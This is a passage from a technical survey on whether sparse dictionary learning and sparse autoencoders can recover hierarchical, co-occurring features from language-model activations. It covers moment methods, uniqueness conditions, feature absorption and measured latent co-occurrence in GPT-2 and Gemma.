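The definition also includes a mild bound on E[xᵢ²ᵈ], to exclude moments that come almost entirely from extremely rare samples. The parameter τ measures both sparsity and co-occurrence. If features fire independently at rate τ and have Gaussian values, the distribution is (d, τ)-nice, but the definition also allows some dependence. Unlike the clustering algorithms, this method works without incoherent columns and with many more than √n active features per sample.

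Some bound on co-occurrence is unavoidable. Barak and colleagues show this with two features that always fire together and have independent standard Gaussian values. If their columns are perpendicular, the pair contributes a round Gaussian cloud to the activations, in the plane of Aᵢ and Aⱼ. Rotating both columns within the plane changes the dictionary but leaves the cloud unchanged, so no algorithm can recover the original columns, however much data it has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about SAEs, that without further assumptions no reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always co-occur. If the values are ±1 instead of Gaussian, the pair contributes one of four points, ±Aᵢ ± Aⱼ. A dictionary containing Aᵢ + Aⱼ and Aᵢ − Aⱼ, scaled to unit length, then explains every sample with one active feature instead of two, so an algorithm that favours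 sparsity would choose the wrong dictionary.

For a nice distribution, Barak and colleagues prove that for every unit vector u,

Σᵢ⟨Aᵢ, u⟩ᵈ ≤ E⟨a, u⟩ᵈ ≤ Σᵢ⟨Aᵢ, u⟩ᵈ + τρᵈdᵈ

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. If the columns spread evenly over all directions, ρ equals m/n. The sum on the left is at least 1 when u is a column. If u isn't close to any column, each ⟨Aᵢ, u⟩ᵈ is tiny for large d, and so is the sum. A vector that makes E⟨a, u⟩ᵈ large must therefore be near a column, provided the error term is small.

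The required d is of order (log ρ)/ε, where 1 − ε is the squared cosine between each recovered vector and its true column. If the unspecified constant is 1, d is about 20 for a dictionary of 16,384 columns in 2,304 dimensions with ε = 0.1. An order-20 tensor in that many dimensions would have about 10⁶⁷ entries. Barak and colleagues describe the algorithm as efficient "only in the theoretical/asymptotic sense".

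Finding the vectors that maximise a polynomial of degree d is hard in general, so the algorithm uses semidefinite programming to compute a pseudo-distribution. This is a list of averages that behaves like the moments of a real distribution in every proof that relies only on squares of low-degree polynomials being non-negative. If it were a real distribution over the maximising vectors, nearly all its weight would lie close to the columns and their negatives. To isolate one column, the algorithm reweights the pseudo-distribution by the square of a product of about log n random linear functions. With a small but not negligible probability, a single column then outweighs all the others, and the top eigenvector of the reweighted second moments points close to it. The algorithm repeats this, excluding the columns it has already found.

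When m is a constant multiple of n, the running time is m^O(log m / log(1/τ)). This is polynomial if τ ≤ m^(−δ) for some fixed δ > 0. If τ is a small constant, the running time is m^O(log m), which grows faster than any polynomial. In both cases τ sets the size of an error term that more samples don't reduce, and the algorithm finds each column only to within a fixed accuracy.

Ma and colleagues keep the same definition of a nice distribution and reduce the time to n^O(d), which is polynomial even when τ is constant. Instead of using the product of log n functions, which was the slow step, they weight the pseudo-distribution by one random linear function ⟨g, u⟩ and take a singular vector of the average of ⟨g, u⟩uuᵀ. This weighting favors one column only slightly, so they add a constraint that spreads the pseudo-distribution evenly and stops an irrelevant direction from dominating. In a hierarchy,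 the overlap between parent and child therefore no longer has to shrink as the problem grows, but it still has to be small, since the theorem requires τ ≤ d^(−O(d)).

### The bound on τ is a bound on normalised overlap

Suppose the values are independent of each other and of the supports, and each feature's value always has the same size. Take d to be a multiple of 4, so that d/2 is even and the signs drop out. The condition E[xᵢᵈ] = 1 then fixes the size of feature i's value at P(i)^(−1/d), and

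E[xᵢ^(d/2) xⱼ^(d/2)] = P(i and j) / √(P(i)P(j))

This is the normalised overlap. Values that vary in size make the left side smaller. With Gaussian values and d = 4, the left side is a third of the overlap.

For a strict child, P(i and j) equals P(child), so the overlap is √(P(child)/P(parent)). In the running example, the overlap is 0.32, compared with 0.016 for an independent pair.

At d = 4, an overlap of 0.32 is only just tolerable. If the two columns are perpendicular and u lies at an angle θ between them, the pair contributes

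cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ + 6t cos²θ sin²θ

to the fourth moment, where t is E[xᵢ²xⱼ²]. If t is below 1/3, the peaks are at the two columns. At exactly 1/3, the expression equals 1 at every angle, so the fourth moment contains no information about where in the plane the columns lie. Two Gaussian features that always fire together have exactly this value. Above 1/3, the peaks move halfway between the columns. For the parent and child, the expression falls from 1 at each column to 0.97 halfway between them. For an independent pair it falls to 0.52.

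The problem gets worse at higher orders. The formal version of the definition bounds every mixed moment by τ, not only the evenly split one. Barak and colleagues show that the two versions agree up to a factor of order d in the exponent of τ, and a strict hierarchy produces a gap of that order. The largest mixed moment of parent and child is E[x_p²x_c^(d−2)] = (P(child)/P(parent))^(2/d). In the running example it is 0.32 at d = 4, 0.56 at d = 8 and 0.79 at d = 20. If the features were independent, it would be 0.04 at d = 20.

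A short calculation shows what this does to the child's peak. Start with u on the child's column and tilt it slightly towards the parent's. In samples where both features fire, the projection grows if their signs agree and shrinks if they don't. Raising it to a high power gives more weight to the growth. Ignoring other features, and with v_c and v_p for the sizes of the two values, the child's column remains a local maximum only if

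(d − 1) · P(parent given child) · (v_p/v_c)² < 1

With equal values, an independent parent that fires on 5% of tokens satisfies this condition up to d = 20. A strict parent, which has a conditional rate of 1, violates it at every even d from 4 up because, as with clustering, the parent is always present in the child's samples.

### Equal moments need equal rates or unequal values

The overlap of 0.32 assumes that the child's values are larger than the parent's. If both features had values of ±1, the condition E[xᵢᵈ] = 1 would require them to fire equally often. A strict child that fires as often as its parent fires every time the parent does, so the overlap would be 1, as in the rotation argument.

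If the child is rarer, its values have to be (P(parent)/P(child))^(1/d) times as large as the parent's. In the running example, that ratio is 1.78 at d = 4 and 1.12 at d = 20. As d increases, the ratio shrinks while the problem it has to offset grows. With this adjustment, the condition for a local maximum just passes at d = 4, where it gives 0.95, but fails at d = 6, where it gives 2.3.

In a hierarchy, the rarer feature need not be larger. Barak and colleagues' results also hold, though, if every E[xᵢᵈ] lies between two positive constants. If the columns differ in length, which is equivalent to the coefficients differing in size, their basic algorithm finds only the longest columns. A modified version lowers its threshold step by step to find the shorter ones, but it needs the columns to be sufficiently incoherent.

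Neither extension relaxes the bound on τ. For example, suppose d = 4 and the unspecified constant in the theorem of Ma and colleagues is 1, so that τ = d^(−d) = 1/256. A strict child could then fire at most once for every 65,536 times its parent fires, and at that limit its values would have to be 16 times as large as the parent's. If the parent fired 50,000 times in a million tokens, the child would fire less than once in those tokens on average.

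### Lift and overlap can disagree

The clustering theorems limit lift, but a hierarchy with high lift can have a small normalised overlap, and vice versa. This is because, for a strict child, lift depends only on the parent's rate, while normalised overlap depends only on the ratio of the child's rate to the parent's.

| Parent's rate | Child's rate | Lift | Normalised overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
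| 5% | 0.5% | 20 | 0.32 |
| 0.5% | 0.05% | 200 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 5% | 4 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 40% | 2 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.001% | 100 | 0.03 |

The third row uses the rates from the toy model in which Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption. Its lift is only 4, but its overlap is larger than in the running example and above the 1/3 at which the fourth moment becomes flat. The last row has a lift of 100 and an overlap of only 0.03.

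Both numbers come from the same cross-term, E[xᵢ²xⱼ²]. It equals the lift when each feature is scaled to unit variance, and the normalised overlap when each is scaled to a unit fourth moment. Overlap is the better guide to whether a moment method can find both columns, because it compares the cross-term with the features' own fourth moments. But it applies only when the features are scaled to a unit fourth moment. The child in the last row would need values 5.6 times as large as its parent's for the overlap of 0.03 to apply. If both had values of ±1, the fourth moment would have no peak at the child's column.

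If both features' rates fall in proportion as the problem grows, the lift rises without limit but the overlap stays the same. Clustering guarantees therefore rule out strict hierarchies asymptotically, while Ma and colleagues' theorem formally allows them when the child is rare enough relative to its parent.

### Subtracting samples does not restore random signs

The third condition, that non-square moments vanish, holds if signs are random and independent, but SAE latents are non-negative. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which finds inputs on which two language models perform differently, uses non-negative latents because its features are meant to be additive. If the true coefficients are also non-negative, E[xᵢxⱼ] is positive for any two features that ever fire together, so the condition fails even if the features are independent.

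Like Novikov and White, Barak and colleagues suggest replacing samples with differences a − a′ = A(x − x′), which makes the odd moments of each single feature vanish. The definition also requires mixed moments such as E[xᵢxⱼ] and E[xᵢ³xⱼ] to vanish, which Barak and colleagues add as an assumption. For independent features, this follows from the subtraction because the differences are also independent.

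It doesn't follow for a parent and a strict child, because their differences usually have the same sign. Suppose both have the value 1 whenever they fire, and let z = x − x′. In the running example, when the child's entry in z is nonzero, the parent's entry is zero only 4.5% of the time. In the other 95.5% of cases, the parent's entry is also nonzero and has the same sign as the child's.

The correlation between the two differences is therefore 0.31, equal to the phi coefficient of the original features. After scaling to unit fourth moments, E[z_p z_c³] is 0.54. The definition requires it to be zero, and Barak and colleagues would relax this only to a bound that shrinks as an inverse power of n. Randomly flipping the sign of whole samples would not help, because it flips both features together.

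The matching signs also move the peaks. With perpendicular columns and no other features, the fourth moment of the differences has only one maximum in the plane of parent and child. It is about 8° from the parent's column, tilted towards the child's, so there is no peak near the child. The relaxed version of ICA also fails on the differences, because the matching signs keep the two from being mean independent. The child's difference averages 0.1 when the parent's is +1 and −0.1 when the parent's is −1.

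## When two dictionaries fit the same activations

Clustering and moment methods both fail to recover the child feature in a strict hierarchy. A better algorithm might find it, but the problem may also have no unique answer. If two dictionaries generate the same activations and both meet every assumption, no algorithm can tell them apart, however long it runs and however much data it has.

### Sliding the child's column

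Let the parent and child have columns A_p and A_c and coefficients x_p and x_c. For any number t,

x_p A_p + x_c A_c = (x_p − t x_c) A_p + x_c (A_c + t A_p)

The right-hand side is the same activation written in a different dictionary, in which A_c + tA_p replaces the child's column. Rescaling the new column to unit length changes the size of its coefficient but not when the column is active.

On tokens with only the parent, the coefficients stay the same. On tokens with both features, the parent's coefficient changes from x_p to x_p − t x_c. It was already nonzero, so the change cannot add an active feature, and it removes one if x_p equals t x_c. In a strict hierarchy, the child never occurs without the parent. The new dictionary is therefore at least as sparse as the true one on every token, for every t, so sparsity alone cannot determine the child's direction.

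A few exceptions to the hierarchy make the true dictionary (t = 0) the sparsest only in some cases. When the child fires alone, any other t changes the parent's coefficient from 0 to −t x_c, so the token needs two columns instead of one. In a million tokens of the running example, suppose one child fires alone on 50 of its 5,000 tokens. Any t other than 0 then adds 50 active coefficients. If the values vary continuously, nothing offsets this increase, and t = 0 gives the sparsest dictionary. But if all values are 1, setting t = 1 removes the parent's coefficient from the other 4,950 tokens. In that case, t = 1 gives fewer active coefficients than the true dictionary whenever the parent is present on more than half of the child's tokens.

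Each child has its own t, so the family in the running example has five free numbers. In a deeper tree, a grandchild's column can include multiples of both its parent's and its grandparent's columns.

The parent's column stays fixed, because tokens with the parent alone determine it, and the child's column always lies in the plane of the original two. Both features also fire on the same tokens as before, except where x_p − t x_c is exactly zero. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use the same identity to argue that hierarchy makes directions ambiguous but leaves firing patterns intact. They prove a version of this for dictionaries that reconstruct only approximately. In their setting, each parent has two children, exactly one of which fires with it, and the values vary. A dictionary whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best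 possible has latents that match the firing of the parent and of each child almost perfectly. The result requires the parent's firing rate to exceed a constant times the combined rate of all the families that the dictionary has no room for.

The firing pattern may be all that matters for detecting a property, but t matters too when steering a model by adding a column to its activations, because adding A_c + tA_p also adds some of the parent.

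### What the values decide

SAE latents are non-negative, so x_p − t x_c ≥ 0 must hold on every token where the child is active, and t can be no larger than the smallest ratio x_p/x_c on those tokens. There is no lower limit, because a negative t raises the parent's coefficient. It also tilts the child's column away from the parent's.

If both features always have the value 1, the limit is t ≤ 1. If the child's value is sometimes larger than the parent's but never more than twice as large, t can still be as high as 0.5. If the ratio of the child's value to the parent's has no upper bound, the limit is t ≤ 0. Peng and colleagues let the two values vary freely between 0 and 1, which leaves the ratio unbounded, so their version of the identity contains only shifts away from the parent.

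The usual SAE penalty on summed activations then determines which of the permitted values gives the lowest loss. With columns of unit length, the sum for a token with both features is

(x_p − t x_c) + x_c ‖A_c + tA_p‖

When t rises by a small amount, the first term falls by x_c times that amount. The second term rises by less, because adding a small multiple of A_p to a vector lengthens it by less than that multiple's own length, unless the two are parallel. The penalty is therefore lowest at the upper limit of t, which gives the true dictionary if the limit is 0 and the dictionary in which the child's column has completely absorbed the parent's if the limit is 1.

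A trained SAE can also go slightly past the limit, since it does not have to reconstruct perfectly. Suppose the two values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that the limit is 0, and the columns are perpendicular. A small positive t causes small errors, and only on the few tokens where x_p is below t x_c. The average squared error grows like t³/12, while the penalty, which has weight λ, falls by about λt/2. At λ = 0.01, the loss is lowest at roughly t = 0.13.

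If x_p and x_c have independent random signs, the new coefficient x_p − t x_c is correlated with x_c unless t = 0, so only the true dictionary satisfies the assumption. The child's column can be recovered from any of the alternatives, because they all contain the same x_c up to scale. Multiplying each activation by its x_c and averaging cancels the parent's contribution and leaves a multiple of A_c. As with moment methods, subtracting one non-negative sample from another doesn't produce the required signs, because the identity is linear and holds for the differences with the same t.

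| Values on the child's tokens | t that satisfies the assumptions | t with the lowest L0 | t with the lowest summed activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always 1, non-negative codes | 1 or less | 1 | 1 |
| Varying, x_p at least r times x_c, non-negative codes | r or less | All tie | r |
| Varying, x_p/x_c arbitrarily small, non-negative codes | 0 or less | All tie | 0 |
| ±1 with independent signs, perpendicular columns | 0 | 1 or −1 | 0 |

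In the last row, an algorithm that minimises L0 without checking the signs would return the wrong dictionary. With t = 1, the parent's coefficient is zero on the half of the child's tokens where the signs agree.

### The singleton intersection property

Sparsity alone can determine a dictionary if the supports are varied enough. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) express this requirement as the singleton intersection property. A collection of supports that occur in the data has this property if, for every feature i, the only feature common to all the supports containing i is i.

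Garfinkle and Hillar's main theorem also requires that these supports each have size k and that every feature appear in the same number of them. The columns in the union of any two supports must be linearly independent. Each support needs more than (k − 1) × C(m, k) samples, any k of which are linearly independent, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. Under these conditions, if another dictionary with m columns reproduces every sample to within a small error ε, using at most k columns each time, then its columns match the true ones up to order and scale, to within a constant times ε. Garfinkle and Hillar prove the same for any dictionary that minimises the total number of active coefficients, given somewhat more samples.

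The noiseless case follows from a counting argument. A competing dictionary has only C(m, k) possible supports, so among more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) samples from one true support, at least k must share a support in the competing dictionary. Those k samples are linearly independent, so they span the subspace of the true support, and the k competing columns must span the same subspace. The two dictionaries therefore share the subspace of every support. The subspaces of all supports that contain i intersect only in the line through Aᵢ.

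For a strict child, every support that contains the child also contains the parent. The spans of these supports intersect in the plane of A_p and A_c, so the property fails for any collection of supports. The value of t remains free, and as it varies, A_c + tA_p covers every direction in that plane except the parent's. The parent satisfies the property as long as it appears with different features across supports.

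The property does not limit lift, and it does not require most pairs of features to ever fire together. In one of Garfinkle and Hillar's examples, the features form a square grid whose rows and columns are the supports, so each feature belongs to two supports that share no other feature. A grid of 16,384 features has 256 supports of 128 features each. If all supports are equally likely, two features in the same row have a lift of 64, more than three times that of the parent and child in the running example, and each feature never fires with 98% of the others. The dictionary is still unique, because no feature fires in more than half of the samples where another fires.

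This kind of uniqueness guarantee is far from practical. Even with a small collection of supports, the general bound on the number of samples is m(k − 1)C(m, k) + m, which is about 10¹⁷⁴ for m = 16,384 and k = 59. Overestimating the dictionary's size also weakens the guarantee, because each extra column can remove it for up to r − 1 of the true columns, which is 58 in the construction that gives the sample bound.

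Peng and colleagues prove uniqueness against a wider class of alternatives, including dictionaries of other sizes. Any exact dictionary with fewer columns than the true one must use at least 2k columns on some input. But their theorem requires every possible set of k features to occur, with sufficiently varied values. Exclusive siblings and strict children both violate this requirement.

### Two sufficient conditions with random signs

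Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan reduce the number of samples to a polynomial by making stronger assumptions about the nonzero values, which must have independent, symmetric signs and sizes between 1 and a constant. The supports are arbitrary apart from one condition, and k can be almost as large as n.

The uniqueness proof uses a test for whether a unit vector z is close to a column of the dictionary. The test builds a histogram of |⟨z, a⟩| over all samples. If z is the column Aᵢ, the values are near 0 when feature i is off and at least 1 when it is on. If z is far from every column, either almost no values reach 1 or a noticeable share fall between 0 and 1. Applying the test to a fine grid over all unit vectors finds every column, which proves that the dictionary is unique, but this takes exponential time and is not a practical algorithm. The same paper turns the test into a polynomial-time algorithm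 for data that include some samples with random supports.

The test works if, for each feature i and each small set T of other features, a noticeable share of samples contain i and nothing in T. The size of T can be up to a power of log m. The proof uses this condition when z has sizeable inner products with several columns. Some samples then contain just one of the corresponding features, and on those samples |⟨z, a⟩| falls in the forbidden gap.

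A strict child fails this separation condition when T contains only its parent. Exclusive siblings cause no difficulty, since they never appear together. A parent also fails if it never fires without at least one of its children. For example, "starts with L" fails if its children are the upper-case and lower-case versions, because no samples of the parent remain when T contains both. The parent in the running example passes because half of its tokens have no child.

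When all values are ±1, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan give an alternative condition that does not require separation but does require every three features to fire together on a noticeable share of samples. A strict hierarchy is compatible with this condition, but exclusive siblings violate it because they never fire together. Even for independent features, the condition requires a lot of data. With 59 of 16,384 features active, the average firing rate is 0.36%, and three independent features with that rate would fire together on about 47 tokens in a billion.

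Triples are required because, when values are ±1, a mixture of columns can produce the same kind of histogram as a true column. Suppose z has an inner product of 1/2 with each of two columns and almost 0 with the rest. When both features fire, ⟨z, a⟩ is 0 or ±1, as it would be for a true column. The test for ±1 values therefore also averages all the samples for which ⟨z, a⟩ is close to 1. This average has length about 1 for a true column but about √2 for a mixture of two. If z has an inner product of 1/2 with three or four columns, the histogram may not reveal the mixture unless there are samples in which three of those features fire together, which can produce a value of 3/2.

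These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a feature that violates one may still be identifiable. Exclusive siblings without a strict parent violate the triple condition, but they can satisfy the separation condition, which is enough by itself. A strict child violates the separation condition, but its direction is still determined if values are ±1 with independent signs. For example, suppose the columns are perpendicular, there are no unrelated features, and z lies in the plane of parent and child. Tokens where only the parent is active give |⟨z, A_p⟩|, which must be 0 or 1 to pass. If it is 1, z is the parent's column, and if it is 0, z is the child's. Showing that a dictionary is non-unique therefore requires a separate proof, such as an explicit second dictionary.

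### Four vectors with no unique answer

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan give such a proof for an example in which every pair of features co-occurs. Take four perpendicular unit vectors A₁ to A₄ and define

B₁ = ½(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄)

B₂ = ½(A₁ + A₂ − A₃ − A₄)

B₃ = ½(A₁ − A₂ − A₃ + A₄)

B₄ = ½(A₁ − A₂ + A₃ − A₄)

The B's are also perpendicular unit vectors. In every sample, two of the four features are active, with independent values of ±1, and all six pairs are equally likely. Each of the 24 signed pairs of A's then equals one of the 24 signed pairs of B's, and they match one to one. For example, A₁ + A₂ = B₁ + B₂ and A₁ − A₂ = B₃ + B₄.

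Both dictionaries therefore generate exactly the same distribution of activations. They have the same firing rates and sparsity, and the signs are independent in both. Other features can be added without changing this. With many such blocks side by side, the number of indistinguishable dictionaries grows exponentially in k.

The pairwise statistics show little sign of the problem. Each of the four features fires on half of the samples and each pair fires together on a sixth, so the lift is 0.67 and the normalised overlap is 0.33. In any pair, each feature fires without the other on two thirds of its samples. The problem appears only in larger groups, because no three of the features ever fire together and none fires without at least one of the other three. Measuring co-occurrence pair by pair could not rule out a structure like this.

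The example has the singleton intersection property, but its values don't vary enough. Because they are all ±1, the samples from a pair of features lie on only two lines in their plane, which is too few for general linear position. If the sizes varied continuously, a typical sample would need two of the A's but all four of the B's, and sparsity would identify the right dictionary. For the strict child, independent signs determine the direction, but varying the values does not, because the identity still holds for every t. Language-model features are more likely to have varying values than independent signs. If their true coefficients are non-negative, like those of an SAE, they cannot have random signs.

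### Why absorption lowers the loss

With non-negative codes and unit values, every t from 0 to 1 fits perfectly. Chanin and colleagues prove that the SAE loss then decreases steadily towards t = 1. They take perpendicular unit columns, an SAE without biases, and a parameter δ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption. The two latents have the following weights:

- the parent's latent has encoder A_p − δA_c and decoder A_p,
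- the child's latent has encoder A_c and decoder A_c + δA_p.

If only the parent is present, the activation is A_p. The parent's latent fires with value 1, the child's stays off, and the reconstruction is A_p. If both are present, the activation is A_p + A_c. The parent's latent fires with value 1 − δ, because its encoder now subtracts part of the child, and the child's latent fires with value 1. The reconstruction is

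(1 − δ)A_p + (A_c + δA_p) = A_p + A_c

The reconstruction error is therefore zero at every δ. This is the identity with t = δ and an encoder that computes the new coefficients.

The summed activation is 1 on tokens with the parent alone and 2 − δ on tokens with both. If these tokens have probabilities p₁₀ and p₁₁, the average is p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ). This falls at rate p₁₁ as δ increases, so minimizing it favours full absorption if the child ever fires. The reconstruction would be wrong only when the child fires alone, which a strict hierarchy rules out.

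In the running example, the parent fires with one of its children on 2.5% of tokens and alone on another 2.5%. Without absorption, the family uses an average of 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075 active latents per token. With full absorption by all five children, the parent's latent fires only on tokens without a child, and the average falls to 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.05. The wrong dictionary reconstructs the family perfectly with a third fewer active latents. At any δ below 1, the parent's latent still fires weakly and the count remains 0.075. An SAE that keeps only the k largest activations frees a slot only once absorption is complete, whereas the penalty on summed activations falls with every increase in δ.

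The size of the saving depends on whether the decoder columns are kept at unit length. In the proof, the child's column has length √(1 + δ²), so it grows with absorption. Many SAEs fix the length at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by lengthening the columns and scaling down the activations. The child's latent then has to fire at √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, and the sum on tokens with both features falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. The family's summed activation in the running example still drops, from 0.075 to 0.060, a saving of a fifth.

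In the running example, no two children fire together, so each can absorb the parent completely. If two children did fire together and each had absorbed the whole parent, the reconstruction would contain A_p twice, and the parent's latent could not go negative to correct it. To avoid this error, the shares of the parent that the two children absorb would have to add up to at most 1.

Unit values also matter, because when the parent's size varies, a single activation of the child's latent cannot encode both the parent's size and its own, and absorption tends to be partial. In a toy run by Chanin and colleagues with a parent of varying size, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 and the child's at 1.27 when both true values were 1. The identity gives the same values at t = 0.78 with unit-length columns.

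The proof compares SAEs along one path, from no absorption to full absorption. This is enough to show that the true dictionary does not minimise the loss under these conditions, but not that training follows this path or that no better solution exists elsewhere.

### Spurious minima

Training can also get stuck at a suboptimal solution. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study the shape of the loss for SAEs and related methods and trace absorption to such solutions.

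Their analysis replaces the reconstruction loss with a simpler one that counts only inputs on which a single feature is active. Each feature d contributes the squared error in reconstructing its own column, weighted by the probability that d fires alone and by its average squared value. Within a region where the same features activate the same latents, this loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed, but not in both together.

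The simplified loss can be zero even when the SAE recovers none of the true features. Tang and colleagues show that it is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs each column on its own, and many settings achieve this when there are more latents than features. In an extreme case, for n-dimensional activations, an SAE whose latents are any n perpendicular directions and their negatives reconstructs every activation perfectly, whatever the features are. With 2,304 dimensions, that takes 4,608 latents, far fewer than the 16,384 in a small Gemma Scope SAE. About 2,304 of them would be active on each token, so a sparsity penalty excludes this solution. The penalty does not exclude absorption, which uses fewer active latents than representing the true features would.

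Tang and colleagues also prove that the simplified loss has many partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. A partial minimum with a positive loss exists for every division of the features among the latents that an encoder can produce and in which at least one latent responds to several features. Their smallest example has two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent responds equally to both features and outputs their average, while the other never fires. The loss is 1, although a solution with a loss of 0 exists.

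Training can move away from a partial minimum because it changes the encoder and decoder at the same time. In this example, the active latent can rotate from the average to one of the true features while the loss stays at 1. The dead latent prevents further progress because it receives no gradient. This agrees with a result on Llama 3.1 8B, where Tang and colleagues reached a lower final loss by periodically reinitialising dead latents.

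For absorption, they consider a parent concept that is present exactly when one of its sub-concepts is. They prove that if an encoder has one latent per parent, each responding to all of that parent's sub-concepts, then another encoder exists in which one sub-concept has moved to its own latent. In their example, the "Dog" latent responds to golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds, but not to border collies, which have their own latent. By the earlier theorem, this pattern can occur at a partial minimum.

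This explanation has a gap when the parent has its own column of A in a = Ax. A strict child never fires alone, so its weight in the simplified loss is zero. Under the paper's definition of hierarchy, the parent never fires alone either, so the whole family drops out of the loss. The theorem applies more naturally if "dog" is only a name for a group of breeds and has no separate direction, but then there is no parent direction to absorb. The approximation also requires each feature to fire on at most 1/m of inputs, which means at most one active feature per input on average. At that rate, the bound on the approximation error is as large as the largest possible reconstruction error, so the result is informative only for much sparser data, whereas the Gemma Scope SAE has about 59 active latents per token.

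The two accounts of absorption also suggest different remedies. If absorption were a spurious minimum, better optimisation would help, for instance through restarts or reviving dead latents. In the setting of Chanin and colleagues, the absorbed solution has a lower loss than the true dictionary, so even a perfect optimiser would not recover the true dictionary. Recovering it would require a different objective or additional information.

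Tang and colleagues propose adding information by anchoring, a penalty that pulls some latents towards known directions. With artificial data they use the true columns, which would set t to 0 for an anchored child. With real data they use the normalised average activation of each labelled class. For a strict child with unit values, that average contains A_p and A_c in equal amounts, plus the average of whatever else is active. The anchor would pull the child's latent towards t = 1, the fully absorbed direction.

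## Co-occurrence measured among the latents of language models

Most of the theorems assume a limit on how often two features fire together, so their relevance to language models depends on whether features stay within it. Nobody can observe the features, but several groups have counted how often latents fire together and found that they do so more often than chance would produce. These groups count over different stretches of text and use different measures, and few publish the firing rates needed to compare their results with the theorems.

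### Clusters in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, asked what share of latents people would understand better in groups than one at a time. They studied SAEs of several widths for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. For each SAE, they built a graph linking latents that often fire together and looked for clusters in it. Clarke (2024), in *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, reported that latents co-occur more often than expected by chance even in large SAEs, and that the latents in a cluster can together map out a single subject, such as the days of the week or the position of a token in a web address.

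In a comment on *Broken Latents*, a post about SAEs trained on toy data, Clarke describes two typical shapes of cluster. In compositional clusters, one hub latent fires with many others. One such cluster has a latent for each weekday and a hub whose activity depends on whether the token begins with a space. If the weekday latents never fire together, this cluster looks like a parent with mutually exclusive children. In clusters for ambiguous text, nearly every latent fires with every other. One exception is a cluster for positions in a web address, which seems compositional but has no hub.

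When a weekday latent and the hub fire together, each fires at about half the strength of the weekday latent alone. A latent's strength therefore depends on which other latents are active, and this affects methods that use moments. The fourth-order cross-term between the two latents is about one-sixteenth of what it would be if both fired at the weekday latent's full strength.

According to Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, the graphs of Clarke and colleagues use the Jaccard index. For a Jaccard index of J, the normalised overlap lies between 2J/(1 + J), if both latents fire equally often, and √J, if one never fires without the other. For J = 0.1, the range is 0.18 to 0.32. Calculating lift also requires the firing rates. At J = 0.1, lift is about 50 for two latents that each fire on 0.36% of tokens, and 1.8 for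 two that each fire on 10%.

The clusters become smaller and rarer as SAEs get wider, and Clarke suggests that co-occurrence may occur mainly in small SAEs with coarse latents. The likely cause is splitting, where a wide SAE has several specific latents in place of one general latent. In *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, for example, the smallest SAE has one latent for all weekdays, while the largest have one for each day plus some that cover several days.

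Splitting latents can lower their Jaccard index without changing their lift. Suppose two latents each fire on a share p of tokens and fire together on a share q. A wider SAE splits each into two equally common halves that never fire together, and the two splits are unrelated. Each half then fires on p/2, and a half of one latent fires with a half of the other on q/4. The lift is still q/p², but the normalised overlap falls from q/p to q/(2p), and the Jaccard index falls by about as much. Fewer clusters in wider SAEs are therefore a favourable sign for moment methods, whose conditions concern overlap, but not necessarily for clustering methods, whose conditions concern lift.

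### Counting by token or by block of text

In 2024, *The Geometry of Concepts* tested whether latents that fire together also point in similar directions. It used an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE had about 16,000 latents, of which 41 were active per token on average. A latent counted as firing if its activation exceeded 1, and two latents counted as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. The counts cover at most four blocks from each of 50,000 documents, or up to 200,000 blocks (about 51 million tokens).

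The researchers computed five measures of affinity from the counts, including Jaccard and phi, and grouped the latents by each. All five produced a group of latents for code and mathematics. With three groups, the English-language latents also separated into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. The groups based on phi matched the latents' directions best. In two tests against random arrangements, the match between co-firing and direction was 954 and 74 standard deviations from chance.

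The counts can't be converted to token-level lift, because blocks are too long. A latent that fired on 0.25% of tokens, the average here, would appear in 47% of blocks if its tokens were scattered at random. Its block-level lift with any other latent then couldn't exceed 2.1, although its token-level lift could be as high as 400. Real latents tend to fire in bursts, so they appear in fewer blocks and their block-level ceiling is higher. Block counts also don't show when two features never occur on the same token, as with "Monday" and "Tuesday", which often appear in the same paragraph.

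Winnicki and colleagues computed Jaccard indices between latents over the sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters of a biology textbook, using an SAE with about 65,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A latent counts as present in a chapter if it is present in any of the chapter's sentences. In the sentence-level graph, the latents of each chapter lay near one another. This is less surprising given that the researchers had already filtered the latents partly by how strongly they concentrate in particular chapters. As with the blocks, co-occurrence over these longer units mainly reflects shared topics, whereas the theorems concern features that add up in a single activation.

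### Direct and indirect dependence

Two latents can fire together because both are related to a third. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* uses a method intended to remove such indirect links, applied to an SAE with about 131,000 latents at layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B and text from the FineWeb corpus. For each latent, the method shortlists other latents with correlated activations, then predicts the latent's activation from the shortlist with LASSO, a regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. A link remains only if each latent helps to predict the other. The procedure runs 30 times on different samples, each time with a null run that shuffles every latent's activations separately, which removes the dependence between latents while preserving their firing rates.

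| Link appears in at least | Observed links | Expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 samples | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 samples | 31,429 | 110 |
| 10 samples | 5,286 | 0 |
| 30 samples | 302 | 0 |

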